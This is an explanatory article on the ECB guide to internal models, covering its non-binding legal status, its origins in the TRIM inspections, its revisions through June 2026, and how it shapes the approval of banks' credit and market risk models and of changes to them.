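# The ECB guide to internal models: how it was written, revised and used in supervision

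## What is the ECB guide to internal models, and is it binding?

The ECB guide to internal models sets out how the European Central Bank (ECB) interprets the EU rules on banks' own risk models. Large euro area banks may use such models, with the ECB's permission, to calculate how much capital they must hold. The ECB has supervised these banks directly since 2014. It developed the guide as part of a large review of banks' models, and published the first full version in October 2019 and the current one in June 2026. The guide is not legally binding, but banks complain that in practice they have to follow it, because the ECB also decides whether they may use their models.

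### Risk weights, and what a model replaces

A bank's capital is mostly money that its owners have put into the business or left there. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. EU law requires capital of at least 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), with further requirements on top. To calculate RWA, the bank multiplies each exposure by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier lending, and adds up the results.

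Under the standardised approach, the rules fix the weights. An internal model replaces them with weights based on the bank's own data. For example, a hypothetical €100 million portfolio of loans to companies with a standardised weight of 100% counts as €100 million of RWA and needs €8 million of capital. If the bank's model produces a weight of 60%, the same loans count as €60 million and need €4.8 million. The bank can use the other €3.2 million to support new lending, or pay it out.

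For credit risk, this is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which relies mainly on two estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if that happens. With a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 40%, the bank expects to lose 0.5% × 40% × €100 million, or €200,000, in an average year. Capital is meant to cover losses in bad years, so a formula in the law uses the two estimates to calculate the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, then subtracts the expected loss.

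If the loans are to larger companies and have two and a half years to run, the formula turns those estimates into a weight of about 62%. Raising the PD to 1% increases the weight to about 82% and the capital requirement from roughly €5 million to €6.6 million. Because a change of half a percentage point in one estimate can add about a third to the requirement, banks and supervisors argue over details such as how many years of default data a bank should use.

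The saving is limited because, once a recent reform is fully in force, a bank's total RWA may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If the invented portfolio were the whole bank, the bank would need €5.8 million of capital rather than €4.8 million. A transitional rule lowers the floor by letting banks apply a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% to many companies without a credit rating when they calculate it. The rule lapses after 2032. The European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby, objects to this in its *Response to targeted consultation on the competitiveness of the EU banking sector* (2026).

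In notes to the July 2025 version of the guide, the ECB (2025) reported that the banks it directly supervises calculated about 60% of their credit RWA with internal models as of June 2024. Credit risk made up about 83% of their total RWA, so credit models alone produced roughly half of the total.

### Where the guide stands in the law

The main law is the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) of 2013, since amended. The ECB (2026) acknowledges in the guide's foreword that the CRR requires it to grant permission to use an internal model if a bank meets the conditions. But many of the conditions are broad and require judgement, such as the condition that a rating model have good predictive power.

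Technical standards fill in part of the detail. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, drafts them, and they bind once the European Commission adopts them. Lawyers call such acts "Level 2" measures, and *Regulatory architecture and competitiveness* (Berger and Cichon, 2026) stresses that they are legally binding. They also bind the ECB as supervisor, because the regulation that gave it its supervisory tasks makes it subject to them, in a passage that the Swedish legal database lagen.nu reproduces.

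The EBA also issues guidelines, which are not binding, although supervisors must make every effort to comply with them. The ECB guide ranks below these guidelines. In *Making supervision simpler*, Frank Elderson (2025), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained that when a rule is broadly worded, the ECB looks first for a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, then for an EBA guideline, and relies on its own view only if it finds neither.

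In its 2023 response to the *Public consultation on the revised ECB guide to internal models*, the French Banking Federation urged the ECB not to prescribe how banks should estimate credit conversion factors (the share of an undrawn credit line that a bank expects the customer to draw) before the EBA had written its guidelines on the subject. The ECB kept its text at the time, but gave way in June 2026 and removed the material while the EBA was preparing those guidelines.

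The ECB wrote the guide to show banks how it intends to apply the rules when it assesses their models, and to help its supervisory teams take the same approach to banks in different countries. The guide is about 370 pages long. It opens with a chapter of overarching principles for all models, covering topics such as documentation, data, validation and, since 2025, machine learning. The credit risk chapter covers the definition of default and the estimation of probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). Market risk, the risk of losses when prices move against a bank's trading positions, has two chapters because the EU has postponed its new rules and some banks still use models built for the old ones. The last chapter covers counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative or similar trade defaults while it owes the bank money.

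According to the foreword, the guide should not be read as going beyond existing EU and national law, and the ECB does not mean it to replace or overrule that law. The ECB also undertakes to consider a bank's particular circumstances when applying the rules to it. In the guide, "best practice" means a measure that, in the ECB's view, ensures compliance in a prudentially sound way. Other measures may do so too, and a bank that complies by another route need not adopt the one the ECB describes. Elderson has since said that the phrase does not do justice to banks of different sizes and business models, and that the ECB normally speaks of "good practice". The 2026 guide still uses "best practice".

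Elderson also explained the wording of ECB guides. "Must" and "shall" signal an obligation that the legislator created, "expects" and "should" signal an expectation, and "recommends" signals a good practice. But "should" sometimes covers a legal obligation too. For example, the ECB writes that a bank's register of models "should" contain certain items, yet for credit risk a binding technical standard also specifies what the register must contain. A bank that took every "should" as optional would sometimes break the law, so it has to check the ECB's references each time.

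### Whether an expectation can work like a rule

A bank stays on the standardised approach or its old model until the ECB approves a new one, so the bank has to make the case for the change. Most other supervisory expectations concern something a bank is already doing, and the supervisor has to decide to intervene. A bank that follows the guide knows in advance how the ECB reads the CRR, while one that prefers another method has to persuade examiners who work from the guide that its method also complies. In the invented portfolio, €3.2 million of capital depends on the ECB's decision.

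The guide's purpose adds to the pressure to follow it. In questions and answers that it has since withdrawn, the ECB (2024) said the aim was for the rules on internal models to be understood and applied consistently. The more consistently the guide leads supervisory teams to apply the rules, the less room any one team has to accept an unusual solution.

Banks have raised this point in each consultation. In 2018 the European Banking Federation asked the ECB to clarify that it would not hold banks to draft standards that were not yet binding. The complaints in 2023 were more specific. Under the IRB approach a bank sorts borrowers into grades, each with its own PD, and EBA guidelines allow it to calibrate those PDs across a wider group of grades. The ECB's draft ruled out using such methods to get round a shortage of data in a single grade. In its response to the *Public consultation on the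 revised ECB guide to internal models* (2023), the Federation objected that this took away "de facto" an option the EBA had explicitly granted.

The German banking associations went further and alleged that the draft conflicted with binding law. Under the draft, an outside firm that had helped develop a bank's rating models could do validation work only after a cooling-off period. Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, in *Comments ECB Consultation on revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2023), pointed to a technical standard on rating systems that several banks share. The standard lets the firm that developed such a system help test it on the pooled data, while each bank's own validators still make the final judgement.

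These submissions come from interested parties commenting on a draft, and they do not show that the ECB ever refused a model solely for departing from the guide. The German example is the strongest because anyone can compare the draft with the article it allegedly contradicts. In *Simply Competitive* (2025), the European Banking Federation argued more broadly that technical standards and guidance without clear mandates had blurred the line between binding and non-binding rules. That complaint is weaker because it groups texts that are plainly binding with texts that plainly are not.

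Legal scholars call documents of this sort soft law. Gentile (2021), in *To be or not to be (legally binding)?*, notes that soft law can have legal effects without being binding, for instance by shaping how others interpret a rule. Gentile examines two judgments, one of which arose from a challenge by the French Banking Federation to EBA guidelines on retail banking products. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the guidelines had no binding effects, so nobody could ask it directly to annul them. It still reviewed their validity because a national court had referred the question, and it found them valid.

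In a more recent case, the ECB's own supervisory team for Banco Santander emailed the bank in October 2024, telling it that it must deduct certain tax assets of its Brazilian subsidiary from its capital. Santander sued the following month, asking the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul what it called a "supervisory decision", according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 25 November 2024* (2025). The ECB replied that the email was informal and not binding.

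On 17 March 2026 the court rejected that defence. Huertas recounts in *When does an informal ECB communication become a challengeable act?* that the judges looked at substance rather than form. The email applied the CRR to one bank's facts and gave the ECB's definitive position. The ECB also conceded that it could fine Santander without taking a further decision, and it may treat a breach as intentional if a bank persists after a warning. If the email had not been open to review, Santander would have had to defy its supervisor to get before a judge.

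The order settles only that the court will hear the case, which does not concern a guide. Its reasoning probably gives banks little help in challenging the ECB's guide, which is addressed to all of them without being applied to any particular bank. A letter telling one bank that its LGD model fails the CRR, for reasons set out in the guide, would look more like Santander's email. Even then, the court might make the bank wait for the formal decision on its model application. In an earlier case, *ABLV Bank v ECB*, it declined to review an ECB assessment that merely prepared another authority's decision. The decision on a model application has to be binding because a permission changes the bank's legal position (ECB, 2019).

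So the bank's surest legal option is to challenge the refusal, and Elderson directs banks that disagree with the ECB's reading to do so before the ECB's Administrative Board of Review or in court. By October 2025, banks had brought some 111 cases against the ECB over supervision of all kinds. The courts had decided 88 and sided with the ECB in almost 80% of them. Elderson also denied that the ECB enforces its expectations indirectly. He said it acts only when a bank has left a risk uncovered, and tailors the measure to that bank. This is a fair answer for supervision in general, but it is weaker for a bank that needs permission, because the bank can't get it until the ECB is convinced and has to stay on its old model during a lawsuit. The CRR does protect the bank, since the ECB must grant permission if the bank meets the conditions, and can't lawfully refuse just because the bank departs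 from the guide.

The ECB has since tried to change how its staff use such documents. On 26 June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced the results of a review of about 130 guides, letters, reports and methodologies. It discontinued around 40 of them and stressed that the rest create no new legal obligations. It kept the guide to internal models but removed the pages on credit conversion factors. The ECB's *Supervisory policy documents* page, which sets out a new classification, describes the expectations in a guide as a "starting point" for dialogue with a bank. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, wrote that departing from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction", and promised training that would in time reach most supervisory staff. The ECB had long described its guides as non-binding, so the need for training suggests that staff had not always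 treated them that way.

Advisers to the banks expect a modest change. In *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026) write that the ECB's publications may in practice have worked as "quasi-rules", and they welcome the greater scope for other approaches. But they warn that telling a worried supervisor the guidance is non-binding will not be enough. They advise a bank that departs from an expectation to keep a written explanation of the legal requirement, the alternative it chose and the evidence that the alternative works.

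## How was the guide drafted, and what did each revision change?

The ECB began the guide as a working text for its own inspectors. In 2016 it launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), a review of the models that large banks were already using, and it needed inspectors from different countries to judge those models the same way. The ECB revised the text during the inspections, turned it into a general guide in 2019, and has revised it three times since.

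### The problem behind TRIM

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors began to suspect that banks with similar loans were reporting different risk weights. Differences in risk weights are harmless if one bank's borrowers are riskier than another's. But GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA* reports that the EBA could not explain half of the variation between banks by their balance sheets or by regulation, and thought the banks' own methods might account for it.

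The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the project's final report, uses an invented example to show how pooling several years of data can lower a bank's average default rate. Over seven years, the bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400, and its defaults rise from 25 a year to 55. Its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%, and the seven yearly rates average 3.1%. Dividing all 280 defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower counts, 10,300, gives 2.7%, because the later years had more borrowers and lower default rates. The ECB reads the CRR as requiring the average of the yearly rates, but its inspectors found the pooled calculation in several investigations.

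The choice of years can matter more. In another of the ECB's examples, a bank's average default rate is 1.6% if it uses data from 2005 to 2017, and 0.8% if it starts in 2013. The CRR requires at least five years of data, so a bank could argue that the shorter period was enough, even though it excluded the crisis.

It is harder to measure how much of the variation between real banks comes from choices like these. The EBA (2026) tried to in its report on the 2025 credit risk benchmarking exercise, an annual comparison of banks' estimates. For each type of lending, it sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. The average PD rose from group to group, but PDs varied widely within each group and the groups overlapped heavily, whereas they should hardly overlap if PDs follow risk closely. The EBA concluded that past defaults alone did not appear to justify the spread.

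A bank should lose less on a well-secured loan, so the EBA compared each bank's average LGD with the ratio of its loans to their collateral. For lending to companies, the ratio explained only 15% of the variance in average LGD. Even among banks with ratios below 2.5, average LGDs ranged from about 10% to 40%. Risk weights rise in proportion to LGD, so a loan at the top of that range needs about four times as much capital as one at the bottom with the same PD and maturity.

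The data are from the end of 2024, so they show the variation that remained after TRIM. They can't prove that models cause this variation, because a single ratio doesn't capture two things that affect a bank's losses: the kind of collateral it takes and how quickly local courts let it sell that collateral.

### What the inspectors found

TRIM covered 65 banks. Between 2017 and 2019 the ECB and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations, of which 161 dealt with credit risk, 31 with market risk and eight with counterparty credit risk. They examined nearly all the market and counterparty models, but there were too many credit models to do the same. The ECB chose the credit models that covered the most lending or whose performance was in doubt. It intended the sample to be representative, but choosing models partly for suspected weaknesses probably made the results look worse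 than a random sample would have.

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, meaning shortcomings that a bank had to deal with, and rated about 30% of them as serious. In loans to households and small firms, 95% of the investigations that covered LGD produced at least one serious finding about it, compared with 67% for PD. Many PD models were poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones. In every investigation that covered LGD, inspectors found problems in how the bank calculated its past losses.

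Large companies and banks seldom default, so lenders had few losses of their own to use in modelling loans to them, and some had based their LGD estimates on neither actual losses nor representative data. About 60% of the market risk investigations led to a serious finding on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a trading portfolio could lose over a short period. The ECB also criticised how banks organised their validation functions and managed changes to their models.

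The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, but often with restrictions. It issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one "limitation", such as a ban on using a model for certain loans or an add-on to its estimates. The limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved during the same investigations raised the RWA covered by the inspected models by an estimated 12%, or about €275 billion, which requires €22 billion of capital at the 8% minimum. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

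The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently in the past, or because nobody had explained how to apply them. Others came from comparing models with EBA drafts that had not yet become law. So not all of the findings reflected carelessness by banks. This is a good argument for a guide, since banks can't follow an interpretation of the rules that their supervisor hasn't published.

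### Drafting during the inspections

Experts from the ECB and national supervisors wrote the text in groups, one for each main subject. A board of senior model specialists checked it, and the ECB's Supervisory Board approved it. The ECB lists every release at the front of the current guide:

| Date | Release | What the ECB published |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 1.0 | Guide for the Targeted Review of Internal Models |
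| March 2018 | 2.0a | Draft chapter on general topics, for consultation |
| September 2018 | 2.0b | Draft chapters on credit, market and counterparty credit risk, for consultation |
| November 2018 | 2.1a | Final chapter on general topics |
| July 2019 | 2.1b | Final chapters on the three types of risk |
| October 2019 | 2.2 | All chapters in one document |
| June 2023 | 3.0 | Draft revision, for consultation |
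| February 2024 | 3.1 | Final revision |
| July 2025 | 4.0 | Revision for CRR3 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | Revision without credit conversion factors |

The ECB guide first appeared as a single document in October 2019, and the ECB often gives that as the guide's first publication date, as in its July 2025 press release. The 2019 document only combined chapters that were already final. Inspectors had by then been working from the 2017 text for more than two years.

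The first round of inspections ran from spring 2017 to mid-2018 and dealt mainly with trading and with loans to households and small firms. The final chapters on those subjects came out a year later. Inspectors in that round used a text that the ECB had not yet put out for formal consultation, except for the general chapter, which went to consultation in the last months of the round. However, the ECB collected comments on the first version in 2017 and used them in the 2018 drafts.

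The formal consultations drew 1,103 comments. LGD drew the most, with 127, followed by PD with 101. Another 96 were about how to treat market risks that a bank's model leaves out, and 65 were about validation.

The inspections also influenced the guide's content. The September 2018 draft added principles for portfolios with few defaults, just as the second round of inspections turned to them. Inspectors had also found that banks treated unfinished recoveries differently. While a bank is still selling a defaulted borrower's collateral, it doesn't know the final loss. Some banks left such cases out of their LGD data, some counted only the money received so far, and others estimated what was still to come. The guide now sets out how a bank should analyse these cases, including those where it has taken over a property but not yet sold it.

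For market risk, the ECB used cases from the inspections to clarify back-testing, in which a bank compares its model's forecasts with its actual gains and losses. Each day when the loss exceeds the forecast counts as an "overshooting", and too many overshootings raise the capital requirement. Banks sometimes ask to withdraw an overshooting, so the ECB added examples of when they may withdraw one.

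The ECB focused the guide on subjects where it expected differences between banks to have the largest effect on RWA, or where supervisors needed a common interpretation, so it covers some points in great detail and others only briefly.

### February 2024: climate, default and the way back to simpler methods

The next consultation ran from June to September 2023. The ECB received 625 comments from 20 respondents, and about two-thirds of the comments were on credit risk (ECB, 2024).

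The revision asked banks to include climate-related and environmental risks in their models if they find those risks relevant and material. For example, a bank that lends against houses on a flood plain might have to consider whether floods raise its losses. Banks replied that they lacked detailed data and that international work on the subject was unfinished. The ECB's *Feedback statement* (2024) says that the revision adds no new requirement, because the law already obliges banks to take relevant information into account.

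A new section explained what counts as a default. Under EU rules, a borrower defaults when it falls more than 90 days behind on a material amount or when the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full. Two banks that apply this test differently will report different PDs for the same borrowers, however good their models are. Some banks objected to the ECB's treatment of customers who borrow from one banking group in several countries, arguing that a missed payment in one country need not mean default in another. The ECB replied that the group has to judge all of a borrower's debts together, but amended the paragraph.

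For trading, the ECB set out how banks should choose probabilities of default (PDs) when they model the risk that a bond issuer defaults or loses its credit rating. In the counterparty chapter, it added guidance on risks that a bank's exposure model leaves out and clarified when the "margin period of risk" begins. This period runs from the last exchange of collateral until the bank has closed out its trades with a counterparty that has defaulted, and a longer period means a larger possible loss.

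The sharpest dispute was over banks that wanted to give up a model. The ECB had been encouraging banks to simplify their collections of models, and the revision explained how they could return to the standardised approach. But under Article 149 of the CRR, a bank has to show that the change is necessary given the nature and complexity of its exposures and isn't intended to reduce its capital requirement. The ECB wanted banks to apply the same criteria to all similar exposures, to point to reasons that had arisen since they first got permission, and to give "convincing evidence" if the change would save them significant capital.

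Banks said that this went further than the CRR. They complained in particular about weak models on which the ECB had imposed an add-on. Because the add-on raises RWA, a bank that gives up such a model lowers its RWA and looks as if it is trying to save capital. They proposed a safe harbour that would treat a reduction in RWA as negligible if it was no more than 1.5% of the group's RWA for credit risk and no more than 15% of the RWA for the loans in question.

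The ECB rejected the proposal and left the conditions unchanged. It answered that the CRR allows a bank to drop a model out of necessity, not opportunity, and that without common criteria banks would keep models where they lower capital and drop them where they don't. In its view, an add-on corrects an underestimate and so belongs in the comparison. A bank could prove its good faith by offsetting the capital it would save.

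The ECB has good grounds to ask for evidence, since Article 149 requires the bank to satisfy the supervisor. Its demand for reasons that arose after the original permission has weaker support. The ECB inferred it from the word "necessary", but a bank may also find that it never had enough data to support the model. The ECB also disclosed that it had already been using these criteria to decide earlier requests, so in this case the guide described an existing practice.

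CRR3, the 2024 amendment to the CRR, gave banks three years to return to simpler approaches under a lighter procedure. Banks had asked the ECB to anticipate this change in the guide, but the ECB declined because it was not yet law.

### July 2025 and June 2026: keeping up with the law

CRR3 took effect in January 2025 and made parts of the guide out of date. Banks could no longer use their own LGD estimates for loans to other banks and to large companies, where TRIM had led the ECB to impose many restrictions, and they could no longer use models for shareholdings. They could now seek permission to use the IRB approach for one class of exposure at a time, without having to commit most of their lending to it.

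In the July 2025 revision, the ECB replaced the chapter on general topics with one on principles for all models, which includes a new section on machine learning. It moved material specific to credit risk into the credit risk chapter. It deleted paragraphs that contradicted CRR3, such as those on giving some years of retail data more weight than others, but kept most of its expectations on estimating PD and LGD. It also added a reference period that banks can compare with the years they chose for calibrating PDs. This addresses the problem in the ECB's earlier example, where leaving out the crisis halved the default rate.

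This time the ECB held no public consultation. It discussed selected topics with banks at online roundtables in late 2024 and made some adjustments afterwards. It said this approach let it publish sooner after the law changed.

The guide also gained a second chapter on market risk, covering models built for CRR3's new trading-book rules, known as the fundamental review of the trading book. The European Commission had already postponed those rules to January 2026. In July 2025 the ECB reported that the Commission intended to delay them again, to the beginning of 2027, which the European Parliament and the Council were still examining. The rules were still unsettled in July 2026, when the EBA proposed changing its benchmarking timetable because of a draft Commission act on them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on draft ITS amending the implementing regulation on benchmarking*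 (2026). The ECB plans to keep the older market risk chapter until banks have to calculate their requirements with the new models.

In the June 2026 revision, the ECB only removed its material on credit conversion factors, pending the EBA's guidelines. If a company has an unused €10 million credit line, the bank treats €4 million of it as lent at a conversion factor of 40% and €6 million at 60%, so the estimate directly affects RWA. Until the EBA finishes its guidelines, banks that estimate these factors have the CRR but no current ECB text on how to do it.

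### How one passage changed

The ECB's wording can change when the law does, as a passage on the independence of validators shows. Validators test a model and should not answer to the developers who built it. One arrangement that the ECB accepts is to put the two groups in separate units under the same senior manager. Because that manager could favour one side, two EBA draft standards from 2016, one for credit risk and one for market risk, set extra conditions.

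In the October 2019 guide, the ECB called it "good practice" to meet the conditions in the draft credit risk and market risk standards, which the Commission had not yet adopted. The Commission adopted the credit risk standard as Delegated Regulation 2022/439, published in the EU's Official Journal in March 2022. By 2026 the ECB had written that a bank with this arrangement "should" meet the conditions in Article 10(3) of that regulation. The market risk standard is still a draft, and the ECB describes meeting its conditions as "best practice".

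The guide now has two sentences where the 2019 version had one, and the difference between them follows the law. This supports the ECB's claim that it distinguishes between rules and its own preferences. However, the ECB had promised in 2019 to amend or delete such parts when the standards came into force, and it published no new final version until February 2024, nearly two years after the credit risk standard appeared. In the meantime, a bank relying on the guide alone would have mistaken a binding condition for good practice.

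The passage also shows why banks objected to references to drafts. A bank that met the credit risk conditions in 2019 was ready when they became law, but one that reorganised its market risk validators at the same time did so to meet a standard that is still not binding almost ten years after the EBA wrote it.

### Have banks' models converged?

The EBA's latest results, in its June 2026 report, show some convergence in PDs and little in LGDs. The EBA followed the same banks from the end of 2015 to June 2025 so that banks joining or leaving the sample would not distort the trend. Among the 40 banks in the corporate lending sample, the range containing nearly all average PDs narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. The middle half of the banks were about as far apart as before, so the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. PDs also converged for mortgages and for loans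 to other banks. The spread of LGDs stayed the same or shrank slightly.

Supervisors also assessed the estimates that differed from the EBA's benchmarks and, on average, considered almost half of them adequate. In several portfolios they judged 10–13% of the estimates to be too low without good reason, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. The remaining errors therefore tend to reduce the capital that banks must hold.

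The EBA (2026) compared market risk results from 43 banks and found that their value-at-risk figures varied about as little as they ever had. The figures varied more for stressed value-at-risk, which uses data from a period of financial turmoil, and for models of default and downgrade risk in the trading book.

These trends fit the ECB's aims, but they can't show what the guide contributed. In 2016, the year TRIM started, the EBA began its own programme to make credit models more consistent. Its common definition of default has applied since 2021 and its guidelines on PD and LGD since 2022, and the ECB's guide builds on both. The EBA says only that the work of regulators and supervisors "may" explain the narrower spread of PDs. In September 2025, some banks were still using models that did not fully comply with the guidelines, and supervisors did not expect to finish work on some portfolios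 until 2026, so part of the effect has yet to appear.

The ECB calculated that TRIM's restrictions would sharply reduce the spread of LGDs for unsecured loans to large companies. But for many banks the restriction was a minimum set by the supervisor, and in those cases the calculation assumed an average LGD of 45%. Part of the reduction therefore came from giving these banks the same number, whether or not their own models had improved.

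A better test would compare ECB-supervised banks with other EU banks, which follow the same EBA guidelines but are not subject to the ECB's guide. The EBA combines both groups in one series. Even if it separated them, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the guide and the TRIM inspections, because the ECB applied both to the same banks.

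## How does the guide shape the approval of models and of changes to them?

A bank needs the ECB's permission to start using an internal model, and again for every material change to it. The guide describes the evidence the ECB expects in both cases. Until September 2026, the ECB normally inspected a material change to a credit risk model before the bank could use it. Since 1 October, it has let banks make many such changes before any inspection. The new procedure does not cover first approvals.

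### Choosing what to model

A bank may now use the IRB approach for a single class of lending. But once it models one type of loan in that class, it has to move the rest of the class to the IRB approach too, unless the ECB lets it leave out types that are immaterial in size and risk. Without this rule, a bank could model the loans of its domestic business, where the model lowers the risk weights, and leave a riskier foreign branch on the standardised approach.

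The bank can make the move in stages, under a roll-out plan that the ECB approves. The ECB considers that the plan should generally take no more than five years and that the bank should not arrange the stages to save capital. As best practice, it recommends choosing portfolios by objective criteria, such as the cost of building a model and whether the bank has enough representative data.

A bank needs another ECB decision to change the plan, and Delegated Regulation 2022/439 limits the acceptable reasons, which include a merger, a significant change in the rules and the discovery of material weaknesses in a model. Expecting the rules to change is not an acceptable reason for delay, so a bank has to wait until the new rules are binding before it submits a revised plan.

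### The use test

The CRR also requires a bank to use the model's ratings and loss estimates in its own lending decisions, a condition supervisors call the use test. A bank that used its ratings only to calculate capital would gain from every estimate that was too low. If it also uses them to decide on loans, low estimates lead to bad loans, so it has a reason to keep them accurate. The ECB adds that staff who work with the ratings can tell the developers where the model goes wrong.

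The bank should rate a borrower before deciding on a loan and refer to the ratings in its lending policies, for instance when it sets lending limits. Staff who monitor existing loans should learn promptly when a rating worsens. The ECB also suggests using the estimates in pricing, debt collection and provisions for losses, and a bank that doesn't should explain why in writing.

The bank does not have to use exactly the same figures as in its capital calculation. For example, the loss given default (LGD) used to calculate capital reflects losses in a downturn, but the bank may remove that effect when it prices a loan if it documents and justifies the difference.

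Loan officers may override a rating when they know something relevant that the model leaves out. The bank must record each override and analyse how the borrowers perform afterwards. The ECB wants tighter limits on overrides that improve a rating than on those that worsen it, and regards a large number of overrides as a possible sign of a weak model.

Before a bank gets its first permission to use the IRB approach, it must show that it has used rating systems (the models and the data, processes and IT around them) broadly in line with the IRB rules for at least three years. It therefore has to build a system and lend with it for that long before it can save any capital. When the bank later extends the IRB approach to similar loans, its existing experience may be enough.

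### From application to decision

The bank also has to show that the model works in its IT systems. For a first approval, the ECB expects the bank to have installed the model in its live systems or, if the bank can justify this, in a parallel copy of them. The model must produce estimates for all the loans concerned, and the bank must be able to calculate its capital requirement from these estimates and fill in its supervisory reports.

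The ECB does not consider an application ready if the bank's own validators or auditors have found the model materially non-compliant, whether because of one unresolved material deficiency or a large number of smaller ones. The ECB also recommends that internal audit review the whole package before a first application, so that the bank can correct shortcomings before ECB examiners find them.

The examiners then carry out an internal model investigation, usually on site, and the bank can comment before the ECB takes its decision. The ECB can attach conditions, limitations or obligations to a permission. A condition can suspend the permission until the bank has, for example, corrected an error in its data. A limitation, such as an add-on, normally applies from the day the bank starts using the model. An obligation requires the bank to make an improvement by a deadline, which normally runs from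 the day the ECB notifies the bank of the decision.

### Giving up a model

The dispute of 2023 showed that a bank wanting to return to the standardised approach has to convince the ECB that it isn't doing so to save capital. The ECB also expects the bank to consider the foundation IRB approach first. Under that approach, the bank still estimates PDs but the rules set the LGDs, so a bank that lacks data on losses may not need to abandon its model altogether.

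The ECB includes any add-on when it compares the two approaches, so an add-on can determine whether the bank has to prove its motives. Suppose a model gives a risk weight of 90%, an add-on raises it to 110%, and the standardised weight is 100%. Returning to the standardised approach would cut the weight by ten percentage points, so the bank would need "convincing evidence" of a motive other than reducing the weight. Without the add-on, returning would raise the weight, and the bank would be unlikely to need such evidence.

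The bank can support its case by calculating how much capital the standardised approach would require for similar loans that it continues to model. The results may show that it isn't keeping only the models that lower its capital requirements.

These demands are in some tension with the ECB's wish for fewer models. In a press release of 30 March 2026, the ECB (2026) again encouraged banks to use the standardised approach for portfolios that are small, have little representative data or are expensive to model. It advises a bank that wants to give up several models to submit one request for all of them.

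### Which changes need permission

Banks often have to alter a model after approval, for instance because it has begun to predict defaults badly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to credit risk models into three classes, using lists of types of change and numerical thresholds:

| Class | Which changes fall into it | What the bank must do |
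|---|---|---|
| Material | Those on a list of material changes, and those that cut the group's total credit RWA by 1.5% or the RWA covered by the rating system by 15% | Get permission |
| Notified before | Those on a second list, and those that cut the rating system's RWA by 5% | Tell the ECB at least two months before using the change |
| Notified after | All others | Tell the ECB afterwards, at least once a year |

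A hypothetical banking group has €200 billion of credit RWA, of which one rating system covers €10 billion. A change that cuts the €10 billion to €8.4 billion needs permission because it is a fall of 16%, even though the group's total falls by only 0.8%. A cut of 7%, to €9.3 billion, requires two months' notice. If another rating system covers €40 billion, a cut of 8% needs permission because the €3.2 billion reduction is 1.6% of the group's total.

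The thresholds apply only to reductions in RWA, so a change that raises RWA needs permission only if it is on the list of material changes. During the two months' notice, the ECB can object that the bank has put the change in too low a class.

Since the bank classifies its own changes, it has an incentive to choose a low class. The regulation forbids it to split one material change into several lesser ones, and requires it to choose the highest possible class when in doubt. The guide adds that a bank should not combine unrelated changes to reach a lower class. For example, if one change cuts a rating system's RWA by 18% and another raises it by 6%, the combined cut would be 12%, which is below the 15% threshold.

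The ECB also wants a unit independent of the one that classified the change to confirm the class. The data used to measure the effect on RWA should be no more than nine months old when the bank notifies the ECB or applies for approval. If the model runs automatically, the bank should generally recalculate every loan. If analysts contribute their judgement to the ratings, the bank may instead re-rate a representative sample, which also shows whether staff can work with the new version.

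### Putting a change into use

The ECB generally expects a bank to start using a change within three months of being notified of the permission. A bank that needs longer, for instance because it must introduce the change country by country, should say so as early as possible, ideally in the application.

If the model is fully automatic, the bank should replace all the old ratings on the day it starts using the model. It can't do this when analysts have to reassess each borrower, so the ECB allows up to 12 months for non-retail loans, to match the yearly review of ratings. During that time, some borrowers keep a rating from the previous model, and the capital requirement may be too low.

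For material changes that raise the rating system's RWA by more than 10%, the ECB's remedy is a temporary addition to RWA. Suppose a simulation on a sample shows that a change will raise RWA from €10 billion to €11.5 billion. The bank adds the simulated €1.5 billion to its RWA at the first reporting date after the change, then removes a quarter of this amount, €375 million, every three months.

If the bank also re-rates a quarter of the portfolio every three months, and the effect is evenly spread, the total stays at €11.5 billion. After six months, actual RWA has risen to €10.75 billion and the add-on has fallen to €750 million. The method works less well if the bank starts slowly. If it had re-rated nobody after six months, it would report a total of only €10.75 billion. A change that raises RWA by 9% needs no add-on, so the bank can benefit from the old ratings for up to a year.

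### Why the ECB changed the procedure

Banks and supervisors agreed that approvals of material changes took too long. According to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), the number of applications had strained supervisors' resources and caused "undue delays". Thiele, a consultant, estimates in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes* that the wait is 12 to 18 months or more. Koranyi reported for Reuters that the process could delay capital benefits and force lenders to run old and new models side by side for long periods.

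The delay could also hurt supervision. As the EBA (2026) pointed out, banks had to wait before they could correct deficiencies. If a correction would have raised RWA, the bank held too little capital in the meantime.

In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models. Banks' requests for first approvals or material changes triggered more than 90% of them, so at most seven had another cause. Not all these requests were voluntary, because some banks requested changes to address the ECB's earlier findings. But the figures support the EBA's complaint that applications left supervisors little time to investigate models that worried them.

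### Use first, inspection later

Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to use a material change to a credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application, provided that one of its internal control functions credibly confirms that the revised model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. The ECB still grants permission, as the CRR requires, but a material change no longer automatically leads to an on-site investigation.

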